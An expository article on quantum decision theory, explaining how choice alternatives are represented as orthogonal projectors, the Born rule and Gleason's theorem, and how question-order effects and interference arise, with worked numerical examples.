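# Quantum decision theory: representing the alternatives in a choice as projection operators

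## Background: choice probabilities, vectors and projections

Quantum decision theory is a mathematical theory of how people choose between options. It represents each option by a projection operator, an object from linear algebra that physicists use to describe the possible results of a measurement. The probability that a person picks an option is calculated with the same formula that physicists use for measurements. Vyacheslav Yukalov, a physicist at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, and Didier Sornette of ETH Zürich introduced the theory in 2008. It is part of quantum cognition, a field in which researchers use the same mathematics to model judgements, memory and answers to opinion polls. The theory takes only its mathematics from physics and does not assume that the brain is a quantum device.

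### A choice among three offers

Suppose a person may take exactly one of three offers.

| Offer | What the person receives | Average money (euros) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 euros for certain | 64 | 8 |
| B | 121 or 49 euros, on a fair coin toss | 85 | 9 |
| C | 196 euros or nothing, on a fair coin toss | 98 | 7 |

The offers, A, B and C, are the alternatives in this choice. A model of the choice must give the probability that the person takes each one, and these probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Ideally, the model also predicts how the probabilities change when the offers change or when the person has just answered another question.

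The standard starting point is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalized in the 1940s. A utility function u(x) measures how much an amount x is worth to a person. The expected utility of an offer is the average of u over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: U = Σ p(x)u(x). The last column of the table uses the square root as the utility function, so each additional euro adds less utility than the one before. C pays the most on average, but B has the highest expected utility. Everyone with this utility function should therefore choose B with probability 1.

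Yukalov (2021), in *Quantum Uncertainty in Decision Theory*, points out that some fraction of any group prefers each alternative. He writes that unanimity never happens, which is too strong, since hardly anyone would choose 50 euros over 100, but it is a fair description for offers as close as these. Differences in people's utility functions may explain this disagreement, but they do not explain why a single person facing a single choice also acts probabilistically. Yukalov, relying on a review by the economist Michael Woodford, attributes this to noise in the brain. A family of older stochastic theories models such variation by adding random noise to the utilities. The variation is therefore a reason to use probabilities, but it does not settle whether they should be classical or quantum.

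A separate difficulty concerns the direction of people's preferences. Yukalov and Sornette (2008) begin their case in *Mathematical Structure of Quantum Decision Theory* with the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. People first choose between a million dollars for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. They typically take the certain million. They then choose between a 10% chance of five million and an 11% chance of one million, and typically take the chance of five million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), which is the same as 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5). The second requires 0.10u(5) ≥ 0.11u(1). No utility function satisfies both. Adding simple noise does not help much, because as long as people are more likely to choose the better option,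 most should still prefer the safer option in both choices or the riskier option in both.

### Probability as the size of a set

Classical probability theory represents events as sets. If 100 people face the three offers and 30 take A, 50 take B and 20 take C, the sample space is the set of all 100 people. An event is a subset of them, and its probability is its share of the whole, so the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The probabilities of subsets that do not overlap add, so the probability that someone takes one of the two gambles, B or C, is 0.7.

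When there are two questions, the joint event is the intersection of two sets. The people who are under forty and took B form the same set whichever question is asked first, and this set cannot be larger than either of the original two. By the law of total probability, the probability of taking B is the probability of taking B and being under forty plus the probability of taking B and not being under forty. These rules depend on the assumption that every member of the sample space has a definite answer to every question at once.

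Human judgement sometimes breaks these rules. The psychologists Emmanuel Pothos and Jerome Busemeyer, in their review *Quantum Cognition* (2022), describe an experiment by Tentori and colleagues in which people judged a Scandinavian more likely to have blond hair and blue eyes than to have blond hair. This is impossible, because everyone with blond hair and blue eyes has blond hair. The probabilities here are people's own estimates, whereas a decision model aims to predict how often people choose each option. Pothos and Busemeyer also acknowledge that such findings do not refute classical models, some of which can account for them with additional mechanisms. Still, the findings explain why some researchers looked for a probability theory with weaker rules.

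### Arrows in place of sets

Quantum probability replaces subsets with subspaces. A choice between two offers, A and B, can be drawn on a plane with a horizontal axis for A and a vertical axis for B. In the bracket notation of the physicist Paul Dirac, the arrow of length 1 along the A axis is |A⟩ = (1, 0), and the one along the B axis is |B⟩ = (0, 1). Another arrow of length 1, the state |ψ⟩, represents the person's dispositions before the choice. For example, the state |ψ⟩ = (0.8, 0.6) points about 37 degrees above the A axis.

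The inner product of two vectors measures how much they point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching components, so for |A⟩ = (1, 0) and |ψ⟩ = (0.8, 0.6), ⟨A|ψ⟩ = 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the components are complex numbers, one first takes the complex conjugate of those on the left. Perpendicular vectors have inner product zero, and the inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, which for |ψ⟩ is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product, plus a completeness condition that every finite-dimensional space meets.

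A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart that passes through the origin. A projector drops a vector perpendicularly onto a subspace. The projector onto the A axis, written |A⟩⟨A|, is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and it turns (0.8, 0.6) into (0.8, 0). Applying a projector P twice gives the same result as applying it once, which is written P² = P. A projector is also self-adjoint, meaning that its matrix equals its transpose with every entry replaced by its complex conjugate. Self-adjointness makes the projection perpendicular rather than slanted.

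The probability of an alternative is the squared length of the projected state, a rule that the physicist Max Born proposed in 1926. The person takes A with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and B with probability 0.6² = 0.36. The lengths are squared because probabilities must add up to 1. The squares do, by Pythagoras's theorem, whereas the lengths themselves add up to 1.4.

The three offers correspond to three perpendicular axes, and the state (√0.3, √0.5, √0.2) reproduces the shares among the 100 people. Taking either gamble corresponds to the plane through the B and C axes. The state's projection onto that plane has squared length 0.7, matching the result from sets. For a single choice, vectors and sets therefore give the same probabilities.

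The vector and sample-space models differ when a second question has its own axes. In the two-offer example, the experimenter might also ask whether the person feels lucky today, with "yes" along the diagonal |D⟩ = (1/√2, 1/√2). All four entries of its projector are 1/2. It turns the state (0.8, 0.6) into (0.7, 0.7), so the probability of "yes" is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. For a person who is certain to take A, the state is (1, 0) and the probability of "yes" is only 0.5. No state vector lies along both |A⟩ and |D⟩, so the vector model, unlike a sample space, cannot represent someone who is certain both to take A and to feel lucky.

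### Pure and mixed states

A single arrow, called a pure state, can represent one person or a group of people who are all undecided in the same way. For a group of people with different dispositions, or a person the modeller knows less about, the state is a density operator ρ, which is a self-adjoint matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a trace (Tr, the sum of the diagonal entries) of 1. The Born rule then becomes p = Tr(ρP). Asano, Basieva and Khrennikov (2026), in *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making*, give both forms of the rule and note that early work in the field usually considered only pure states.

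An undecided person represented by the arrow (0.8, 0.6) has the density operator with rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36). A group in which 64% of people have firmly settled on A and 36% on B has the density operator with rows (0.64, 0) and (0, 0.36). Both operators give A a probability of 0.64. For the diagonal question, Tr(ρP) is half the sum of all four entries, which is 0.98 for the undecided person and 0.5 for the settled group.

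Asano and colleagues interpret the off-diagonal entries, the two 0.48s, as the strength with which competing alternatives are present together in the person's mind. Choices between A and B alone cannot confirm this interpretation, because neither probability depends on those entries. The entries affect something observable only when the person is asked a second question, whose axes are tilted relative to the first.

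In *Quantum theory of measurements as quantum decision theory* (2015), Yukalov and Sornette give their own reason to prefer density operators. A physicist can sometimes isolate a particle well enough to give it a pure state, but they argue that a decision maker always counts as an open system because, even when alone, a decision maker keeps the memory of many earlier interactions.

### From measurement to decision

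Von Neumann's *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (1932; new English edition 2018) already linked projectors to yes-or-no answers. Its section "Projections as Propositions" assigns to every property of a physical system a quantity that equals 1 if the property holds and 0 if it does not. Since both values satisfy x² = x, the operator E for the property must satisfy E² = E, so it is a projection. The probability of finding the property in a state φ is the squared length of Eφ. Two properties are "simultaneously decidable" exactly when their projectors E and F commute (EF = FE).

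He calls two properties incompatible when EF = 0, meaning that one rules out the other, and Yukalov uses the word the same way. Most psychologists in the field instead use "incompatible" for questions whose projectors do not commute. Calling the first kind "mutually exclusive" and the second "non-commuting" avoids the confusion.

That section of the book discusses only physics, but Yukalov and Sornette also credit von Neumann with remarking that measuring resembles deciding. They list mathematical works by Paul Benioff and Alexander Holevo, from the early 1970s onwards, that developed the analogy, but object that it stayed formal because nobody compared it with people's actual decisions. Niels Bohr had already suggested in the 1930s that quantum ideas might help to describe thinking.

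Psychological applications began in the 1990s. According to Pothos and Busemeyer, the pioneers included Robert Bordley (1998), Andrei Khrennikov (1999), and Aerts and Aerts, who wrote on the statistics of decision processes in 1995. Work with experimental data spread after a special issue of the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* in 2009, and Busemeyer, Pothos and Peter Bruza became central to it. Their models mostly concern questions where answering one affects the answer to another, such as two items in a survey.

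Yukalov and Sornette's theory is a separate line of work. They announced it in 2008 in a letter to *Physics Letters A*, which they posted online the next year as *Quantum decision theory as quantum theory of measurement* (2009). Its basic objects are prospects, which are alternatives together with the feelings or uncertain events attached to them. The probability of a prospect is the sum of a classical part, called the utility factor, and an interference part, called the attraction factor. In *Mathematical Structure of Quantum Decision Theory*, Yukalov and Sornette also explain where the analogy with measurement fails. An outside observer measures a passive particle, whereas a decision maker is active and reaches the decision from within. Each decision maker also has their own state, and every probability in the theory refers to it.

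One research programme with a similar vocabulary works in the opposite direction and seeks to justify the probabilities in physics through decision theory. David Deutsch and David Wallace start from axioms of rational choice and argue that an agent in a many-worlds universe should weigh outcomes by the Born rule.

### The mathematics and the brain

*Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2008) distinguishes two families of theory called "quantum". The first treats the brain or consciousness as a quantum object. The physicist Max Tegmark has criticised such proposals as unrealistic, arguing that contact with the surroundings destroys quantum effects in neurons. Yukalov and Sornette place their own theory in the second family, which uses quantum techniques as a language that generalises classical probability. Pothos and Busemeyer take the same position, as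 do Asano and colleagues.

Yukalov and Sornette cite calculus as a precedent for applying quantum mathematics to human choice, since mathematicians first developed calculus for the motion of planets and it is now used in many fields. This shows that mathematics can be useful outside the subject it was developed for, but not that quantum mathematics fits human choice. Physicists trust the Born rule because of a century of experiments on atoms and light. Those experiments don't show that the rule holds for people choosing between lotteries, so it has to be tested separately there.

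Yukalov has since become more guarded. Yukalov (2023), in *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence*, lists sceptics' objections, including that quantum models of the mind introduce many quantities that nobody knows how to measure, and that they yield numerical predictions only with assumptions from outside quantum theory. He considers the brain a classical object and the analogy with measurement a formal one, useful for suggesting how to build a theory of choice. He then restates his theory in axioms that do not use Hilbert spaces, and maintains that this classical version accounts for the same paradoxes.

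## Representing one set of alternatives by orthogonal projectors

### Building the projectors

A model of a single choice begins with a list of alternatives, A₁ to A_N, of which the person takes exactly one. Zwirn (2024), in *Quantum Decision Theory*, describes a choice of fruit in which a person takes an apple with probability 0.5, a banana with probability 0.3 and a pear with probability 0.2. The alternatives must exclude each other before any mathematics starts, because no formula can make overlapping options exclusive. If the person may take several pieces of fruit, "apple" and "banana" overlap, and the modeller needs a new list whose entries are whole selections. Three fruits give eight selections: nothing, each fruit alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together.

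Next, we give each alternative its own vector |Aₙ⟩ of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. These vectors are orthonormal, meaning that ⟨Aₘ|Aₙ⟩ = δₘₙ, where δₘₙ equals 1 if m = n and 0 otherwise. Three such vectors need a space of at least three dimensions, and the simplest arrangement is one axis for each fruit. Each vector defines a projector, P(Aₙ) = |Aₙ⟩⟨Aₙ|, which has rank one because it projects onto a single direction.

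| Alternative | Vector | Diagonal of its projector | Component of the state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | √0.5 ≈ 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Banana | (0, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | √0.3 ≈ 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Pear | (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 | 0.2 |

All off-diagonal entries are zero. The person's state is |ψ⟩ = (√0.5, √0.3, √0.2), and squaring its components gives the probabilities. Yukalov (2020), in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, calls one alternative "stochastically preferred" to another if its probability is higher. This person stochastically prefers the apple to the banana, but still takes the banana three times in ten.

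The probabilities determine only the absolute value of each component. The state (√0.5, −√0.3, √0.2) gives the same three probabilities, as does any other state, real or complex, whose components have these absolute values. Observing how often people take each fruit therefore does not determine the signs of the components.

Physicists usually combine the projectors into a single operator, called an observable, by attaching a number to each outcome. Zwirn does this too, numbering the options by their place in the list. These numbers are only labels, unlike the measured values, such as energies, used in physics, so renumbering the fruit doesn't change any probabilities.

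### What the conditions assert about the person

The projectors satisfy two equations. The first is P(Aₘ)P(Aₙ) = δₘₙP(Aₙ). For two different alternatives, the product is |Aₘ⟩⟨Aₘ|Aₙ⟩⟨Aₙ|, which is zero because the inner product ⟨Aₘ|Aₙ⟩ is zero. A vector along the banana axis has no component along the apple axis, so a person who is certain to take the banana has no chance of taking the apple.

This is what Yukalov means by "mutually incompatible" alternatives in his 2023 article. His 2020 phrase, "mutually exclusive", is clearer. Such alternatives are never incompatible in the psychologists' sense, because orthogonal projectors always commute, since their product is zero in either order.

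When m = n, the same equation becomes P(Aₙ)² = P(Aₙ). This predicts behaviour only when combined with a rule for how a choice changes the state. Under state reduction, choosing Aₙ replaces ρ with P(Aₙ)ρP(Aₙ), divided by the probability of Aₙ to restore the trace to 1. After the person takes the apple, their state is (1, 0, 0), and if they immediately choose again from the same three fruits, they take the apple with probability 1.

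Yukalov calls this property "choice reproducibility". He defends it by arguing that a person who chooses again immediately has no time to deliberate. This argument covers only immediate repeats. In his theory the state changes over time, so someone offered the same three fruits tomorrow may choose differently. The property also suits some choices better than others. A person asked to name their favourite fruit twice in a row will probably name the same one, but a person who has just eaten an apple may well want a pear next. A modeller could reply that picking a second piece of fruit is a different choice from picking the first.

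Reproducibility also affects how to interpret the probabilities. Yukalov interprets p(Aₙ) either as the fraction of equivalent decision makers who choose Aₙ, or as how often one person chooses it over many repetitions under the same conditions. But if a person chooses an apple with probability one half, reproducibility implies that they would choose it again in all ten of ten immediate repetitions, rather than in about five. The second interpretation therefore requires "the same conditions" to include the state before the first choice, so the person has to become undecided again before each repetition. Asking many people once each avoids this difficulty.

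The other equation is the resolution of unity, ΣP(Aₙ) = 1, where 1 is the identity operator, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying both sides by ρ and taking the trace gives Σp(Aₙ) = Tr(ρ) = 1, so whatever their state, the person takes one of the listed alternatives.

The two equations are not independent. Suppose that the projectors P₁, …, P_N add up to the identity. Multiplying the sum by P₁ on both the left and the right gives

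P₁ + Σₖ P₁PₖP₁ = P₁, with k running from 2 to N,

so the terms P₁PₖP₁ add up to zero. None of them can be negative, because for any vector |v⟩ the number ⟨v|P₁PₖP₁|v⟩ is the squared length of PₖP₁|v⟩. Each term must therefore be zero, which requires PₖP₁ = 0. The same argument works for every other projector in the list. Projectors that add up to the identity thus automatically exclude one another. The converse is false, since the projectors for the apple and the banana exclude each other but leave out the pear.

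### Overlapping vectors and missing options

Mutually exclusive alternatives need orthogonal vectors, even when the alternatives are similar. Suppose a shop sells only red and green apples, and a modeller represents them by vectors 60 degrees apart, |R⟩ = (1, 0) and |G⟩ = (1/2, √3/2). If a person is certain to take a red apple, their state lies along |R⟩ and the probability of red is 1. But the inner product of |G⟩ with this state is 1/2, and squaring it gives a probability of 0.25 for green, when it should be 0. The two probabilities add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

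The total depends on the state. If the state lies halfway between the two vectors, each apple has probability 0.75 and the total is 1.5. If the state is perpendicular to that halfway direction, each has probability 0.25 and the total is 0.5. Some states in between give a total of exactly 1, so a modeller who checks only one state may miss the mistake. Dividing by the total does not help much, because it gives a person who is certain to take red only a 0.8 probability of taking it. The angle between two alternatives in the same choice therefore cannot represent how similar they are. Vectors 60 degrees apart can only represent answers to different questions, whose probabilities need not add up to 1.

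If the list leaves out an option that people choose, the probabilities add up to less than 1. Suppose that 20% of people take none of the fruit and the rest divide as before. The state needs a fourth axis for "none of these" and becomes (√0.40, √0.24, √0.16, √0.20). The three fruit projectors now add up to a matrix with diagonal 1, 1, 1, 0, which is not the identity, and their probabilities add up to 0.8. The modeller can fix this by adding the missing projector, P₀ = 1 − P(apple) − P(banana) − P(pear), whose probability is 0.2. Dividing the three probabilities by 0.8 also restores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but these then describe only the people who take some fruit.

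The omission is harder to notice if the modeller never adds the fourth axis. In a three-dimensional space the fruit projectors add up to the identity by construction, and the model wrongly predicts that everyone takes a piece of fruit. The equation shows only that the listed alternatives fill the space, so the modeller has to examine the choice itself to tell whether the space covers everything people might do. Yukalov remarks that the vectors for the alternatives need not form a basis, meaning a set of axes for the whole space. This is hard to reconcile with the resolution of unity he then assumes, because orthonormal vectors whose rank-one projectors add up to the identity always form a basis.

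### One direction or several

All the projectors for the fruit have rank one. Physicists also use projectors of higher rank when several independent directions share the same measured value, which they call degeneracy. The projector for that value is the sum of the rank-one projectors for its directions. Yukalov and Sornette find this puzzling in decision theory and ask how an event that either happens or does not can correspond to several projectors. In physics, a technique from von Neumann removes the degeneracy by adding a tiny term to the observable, which splits the shared value into several slightly different ones.

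For decisions, Yukalov recommends reclassifying the alternatives until each has one direction. If "apple" covers red apples, with probability 0.35, and green apples, with 0.15, the modeller replaces it with two alternatives on separate axes, and the list of fruit grows from three entries to four.

Merging alternatives reverses this step. Yukalov and Sornette represent "one or the other" of two exclusive events by the sum of the events' projectors. The probabilities add, as they did for the two gambles, so the probability of choosing an apple or a pear is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

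Merging apple and pear into one alternative means adding their projectors. The sum projects onto the plane through both axes, and the length of that projection does not depend on the sign of the pear's component. Projecting onto a new vector between the axes is a different operation. For example, the vector |H⟩ = (1/√2, 0, 1/√2) lies halfway between apple and pear. For the state (√0.5, √0.3, √0.2), its projector gives a probability of 0.67, which falls to 0.03 if the pear's component has a minus sign. Neither number is the probability of taking an apple or a pear.

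Merging also affects the state after the answer. Suppose an experimenter asks only whether the person will take the banana, and the person says no. The new state is the projection onto the apple–pear plane, rescaled to length 1, which is about (0.85, 0, 0.53). If the person then chooses between the apple and the pear, the probabilities are 5/7 and 2/7, as in classical probability. Suppose instead that each person names a fruit and the experimenter counts the apples and pears together afterwards. The combined probability is again 0.7, but each person's state now lies along a single axis. If the next question has |H⟩ as its "yes", the probability of "yes" is 0.95 for someone who has only turned down the banana and 0.5 for someone who has named the apple or the pear. Reclassifying is therefore harmless only if people settle the finer question when they choose.

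Other researchers object less to larger projectors. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, quote a suggestion by Pothos and Busemeyer that the most elementary emotions correspond to single directions and a general one, such as happiness, to a larger subspace. If such elementary answers exist, a model with larger subspaces is a coarse version of a rank-one model, and researchers could test it by asking more specific questions. This is close to Yukalov's advice, but following it requires knowing the elementary answers, which are easy to identify for fruit but much harder for an answer such as "yes, I trust him".

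Representing two choices in the same space is a more practical reason to use larger projectors. Zwirn considers a person who chooses between an apple and a banana, and also between a holiday at the seaside and one in the mountains. If the projectors for the two choices commute and all have rank one in a plane, both choices must use the same two axes. Each fruit is then tied to one holiday, for example the apple to the seaside and the banana to the mountains. Allowing all four combinations takes four dimensions, in which "apple" is a rank-two projector covering apple with seaside and apple with mountains.

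The same thing happens in Yukalov's theory when he adds a second space for the person's feelings. A projector that has rank one in the space of alternatives has a higher rank in the combined space, because taking the apple is compatible with many different feelings about it. For questions that do not commute, the simplest models give each answer a single direction. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues tested these models against existing survey data, and the models failed in the great majority of cases.

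### Gleason's theorem and the Born rule

Raising the components to the fourth power and dividing each by their sum, instead of squaring them, also gives probabilities that add up to 1. The fourth powers for the three fruits are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so this rule gives the apple a probability of 0.66. With a different state, it could also reproduce the observed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

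In 1957 Andrew Gleason proved a theorem that singles out the Born rule. Fiorentino and Weigert (2025), in *Gleason's Theorem for a Qubit as Part of a Composite System*, state it as follows. A measurement is a set of mutually orthogonal projectors that add up to the identity. A frame function f assigns each projector a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers in each measurement add up to 1. If the space has at least three dimensions, every frame function has the form f(P) = Tr(ρP) for some density operator ρ.

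The theorem relies on the same projector belonging to many measurements. The apple's projector belongs to the set apple, banana, pear, and also to a set in which two diagonal directions, (0, 1/√2, 1/√2) and (0, 1/√2, −1/√2), replace the banana and the pear. A frame function has to give the apple the same probability in both sets, a requirement that physicists call noncontextuality. The Born rule meets this requirement because it gives the apple probability 0.5 in both sets, with 0.495 and 0.005 for the two diagonal directions. Under the fourth-power rule, the apple's probability falls from 0.66 in the first set to 0.51 in the second. In three or more dimensions, shared projectors constrain the probabilities enough that only the trace formula satisfies every requirement.

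Gleason's theorem assumes additivity and normalization and derives the squared length from them, so it does not explain why probabilities add. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026), an analysis of the theorem's assumptions, describes the frame function as a combination of additivity and normalization.

Noncontextuality is also a strong assumption about people, because it means that the apple's probability cannot depend on how the experimenter divides up the remaining possibilities. Yet Zwirn takes up quantum models partly because presenting the same options differently changes what people choose, and he cites the view of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson that people often construct their preferences at the moment of choice. A modeller can give the two presentations different states or different projectors, but then the theorem no longer guarantees that their probabilities agree.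 It justifies the Born rule only where people's choices are noncontextual.

The condition on dimension matters because many experiments offer only two options. In a plane, each rank-one projector P has a single partner, 1 − P, so it belongs to only one measurement. As Fiorentino and Weigert explain, one can therefore choose the probabilities for each pair independently. In the earlier example of a person choosing between two offers, taking offer A lay along the horizontal axis and feeling lucky lay along a diagonal. No state makes both certain, but a frame function can assign 1 to both projectors and 0 to their partners. Yukalov accordingly describes the trace formula as uniquely defined only in more than two dimensions.

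Fiorentino and Weigert close this gap by treating the two-dimensional system as part of a larger one. They require f(P) to equal F(P ⊗ 1), where F is a frame function for the larger system and P ⊗ 1 is the projector for the same answer when nobody measures the second part. The combined space has at least four dimensions, so Gleason's theorem gives a density operator for F. Summing over the second part (a partial trace) gives a density operator ρ for the first part, with f(P) = Tr(ρP). In a choice between two options, the second part could be another question or, in Yukalov's theory, the person's feelings. *A Gleason-type theorem for qubits based on mixtures of projective measurements* (2018) instead keeps the two dimensions but allows measurements more general than projectors.

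All these results concern a state that must give probabilities for many questions. With only one set of alternatives, there is only one measurement, and any non-negative numbers that add up to 1 satisfy the frame condition. The Born rule then returns whatever probabilities the modeller built into the state.

### Superpositions, mixtures and a classical model

In the example with two offers, an undecided person and a settled group had the same probability of taking A. The same holds for any number of alternatives. The undecided person has a superposition, |ψ⟩ = Σcₙ|Aₙ⟩, and the settled group has a mixture, Σ|cₙ|²|Aₙ⟩⟨Aₙ|. The proof takes one line. For any density operator ρ,

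p(Aₙ) = Tr(ρ|Aₙ⟩⟨Aₙ|) = ⟨Aₙ|ρ|Aₙ⟩ = ρₙₙ,

which is the nth entry on the diagonal. For both the superposition and the mixture, this entry is |cₙ|². The two states differ only in their off-diagonal entries, which do not appear in the formula. Merging alternatives does not reveal them either, because the probability of a merged alternative is a sum of diagonal entries.

The diagonal entries are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form an ordinary probability distribution. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) defines a class of classical models, called Bayesian models, in which the person has one of a finite number of mental states. The state determines the probability of each answer and does not change when the person answers. A Bayesian model of the fruit choice can have three mental states, one for each favourite, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where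 a person in each state always takes their favourite. This model reproduces the probabilities of the projector model and gives the same fruit when the choice is immediately repeated.

Another Bayesian model has only one mental state, in which the person picks a fruit at random with the same three probabilities every time. It matches the first choice equally well, but the chance of taking the same fruit twice is only 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Repeating the choice can therefore rule out this model, but it cannot distinguish the other classical model from the projector model.

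Zwirn accepts that his formalism is equivalent to ordinary probability for a single choice. He still interprets the superposition as real indeterminacy in the person's preferences, rather than as someone else's ignorance of them. Data from one choice cannot support either interpretation over the other.

The equivalence applies to the state at the moment of choosing. If the state changes while the person deliberates, a superposition and a mixture that start with the same diagonal can end with different ones. With two options, for example, a rotation by 45 degrees turns the state (1/√2, 1/√2) into (0, 1), which makes the second option certain, but leaves an even mixture unchanged. An experimenter who records only the final choice still sees one ordinary distribution. Bayesian models have difficulty only when people answer several questions and one answer affects the next. Tull and Ozawa prove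 that even then, classical models in which a decision may change the mental state can reproduce essentially any data on sequences of decisions.

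## Representing two questions whose order matters

For a single choice, the vector model gives the same probabilities as a classical one. The models can differ when one person answers two questions in a row.

### Two sets of axes in one space

Suppose an experimenter asks a person two yes-or-no questions, "Do you feel lucky today?" (A) and "Will you take this gamble?" (B). Each question has its own pair of perpendicular vectors for "yes" and "no", which are |Ay⟩ and |An⟩ for A and |By⟩ and |Bn⟩ for B. Both pairs lie in the same plane, and a single state gives the probabilities for both questions.

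Let the answers about the gamble lie along the axes, |By⟩ = (1, 0) and |Bn⟩ = (0, 1), and the answers about luck along the diagonals, |Ay⟩ = (1/√2, 1/√2) and |An⟩ = (1/√2, −1/√2). Operators act from right to left, so P(By)P(Ay) projects a vector first onto |Ay⟩ and then onto |By⟩. Its matrix has rows (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 0). The reverse product, P(Ay)P(By), has rows (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0). Since the products differ, the two projectors do not commute.

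Psychologists call questions whose order matters "incompatible". Yukalov's 2023 review uses that word for mutually exclusive alternatives and later also for observables that do not commute. "Takes the gamble" and "declines" commute because they are mutually exclusive, whereas "feels lucky" and "takes the gamble" do not commute, although neither excludes the other.

Two rank-one projectors, |A⟩⟨A| and |B⟩⟨B|, commute only when |A⟩ and |B⟩ are perpendicular or lie on the same line. The product |A⟩⟨A|B⟩⟨B| sends every vector to the line through |A⟩, and |B⟩⟨B|A⟩⟨A| sends every vector to the line through |B⟩. If these lines differ, the products can be equal only if both are zero, which requires the vectors to be perpendicular.

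### How an answer changes the state

In his 2021 article, Yukalov derives state reduction from choice reproducibility. If ρ′ is the state immediately after answer A, reproducibility gives the condition Tr(ρ′P_A) = 1. His solution is

ρ′ = P_A ρ P_A / Tr(ρP_A).

It satisfies the condition because P_A² = P_A and moving an operator from one end of a product to the other does not change the product's trace.

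For a rank-one projector this is the only solution. The condition requires the diagonal entry of ρ′ for |A⟩ to be 1. The diagonal entries are nonnegative and sum to 1, so the others are all zero. A density operator with a zero on its diagonal has zeros throughout that row and column, so the new state is ρ′ = |A⟩⟨A| regardless of the old one.

For a larger projector, the condition has many solutions. After a person turns down the banana in the fruit example, every state in the apple–pear plane satisfies it, including one in which the person is certain to take the pear. The formula gives the state that keeps the person's earlier leaning between apple and pear. Using it therefore adds the assumption that refusing the banana changes nothing else about the person's preferences.

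The probability of answering A and then B is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B in the new state:

p(A, then B) = Tr(ρP_A) × Tr(ρ′P_B) = Tr(P_A ρ P_A P_B).

For a pure state, this is the squared length of the arrow after projecting it onto A and then onto B, without rescaling in between. If both projectors have rank one, then ρ′ = |A⟩⟨A| and the conditional probability is

p(B | A) = Tr(|A⟩⟨A|B⟩⟨B|) = |⟨B|A⟩|².

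This number depends only on the angle between the two vectors. A rank-one model thus predicts that everyone who has just said they feel lucky is equally likely to take the gamble, whether they are habitual gamblers or normally avoid risk. This strong prediction comes from the rank of the projectors rather than from the Born rule.

### A worked example

Tull and Ozawa take an example with these axes from a textbook by Busemeyer and Bruza. The state is |ψ⟩ = 0.8367|By⟩ + 0.5477|Bn⟩. If the experimenter asks about the gamble first, the person takes it with probability 0.8367² = 0.70. If the experimenter asks about luck first, the inner product with |Ay⟩ is (0.8367 + 0.5477)/√2 = 0.979, so the probability of "yes" is 0.979² = 0.96. The two sets of axes are 45 degrees apart, so after either answer to the first question, each answer to the second has probability 1/2.

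The person says they feel lucky and then declines the gamble with probability 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48. In the other order, the probability of the same two answers is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. The full set of probabilities is:

| Answers | Luck first | Gamble first |
|---|---|---|
| Feels lucky, takes the gamble | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Feels lucky, declines | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Does not feel lucky, takes the gamble | 0.02 | 0.35 |
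| Does not feel lucky, declines | 0.02 | 0.15 |

For rank-one projectors, the probability of giving both answers differs between the two orders by |⟨B|A⟩|² × (p(A) − p(B)), where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities of each answer when its question comes first. For "feels lucky" and "declines", this is 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.30) = 0.33, which matches 0.48 − 0.15. The order therefore doesn't affect this probability if the answers' vectors are perpendicular or if p(A) = p(B).

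Chu (2026), in *A quantum model of opinion dynamics on networks*, writes the difference as Tr(ρD), where D = P_A P_B P_A − P_B P_A P_B. This formula also covers larger projectors. D depends only on the two answers, and the state ρ determines how large the order effect is for a particular person or group.

Some states show no order effect even though the projectors do not commute. Suppose half of a group has firmly decided to take the gamble and half to decline it. The group's density operator is half the identity, and every pair of answers has probability 0.25 in both orders. A survey of this group would wrongly suggest that the projectors commute.

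### How the law of total probability fails

The total probability of taking the gamble is 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50 when the experimenter asks about luck first, and 0.70 when the experimenter asks only about the gamble. Classical probability requires these two numbers to be equal if the first question leaves the person unchanged.

The difference comes from adding before squaring. Because the projectors for A add up to the identity, one can split the component of the state along |By⟩ into two parts:

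⟨By|ψ⟩ = ⟨By|Ay⟩⟨Ay|ψ⟩ + ⟨By|An⟩⟨An|ψ⟩ = 0.692 + 0.145 = 0.837.

If nobody has asked about luck, the Born rule gives the probability of accepting the gamble as the square of the sum, which is 0.479 + 0.021 + 2 × 0.692 × 0.145 = 0.70. If the person has already answered the question about luck, the state lies along one diagonal or the other, so the two parts are squared separately and then added, and the last term disappears. This term is the interference, and it equals 0.20. For declining the gamble, the interference is −0.20, which lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.30.

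The density operator shows the same effect with the questions in the other order. In Chu's description, an experimenter asks question B and ignores the answer, which replaces ρ with P(By)ρP(By) + P(Bn)ρP(Bn). In the example, ρ has rows (0.70, 0.46) and (0.46, 0.30), and asking B sets both off-diagonal entries to zero. The probability of feeling lucky is half the sum of all four entries, so it falls from 0.96 to 0.50.

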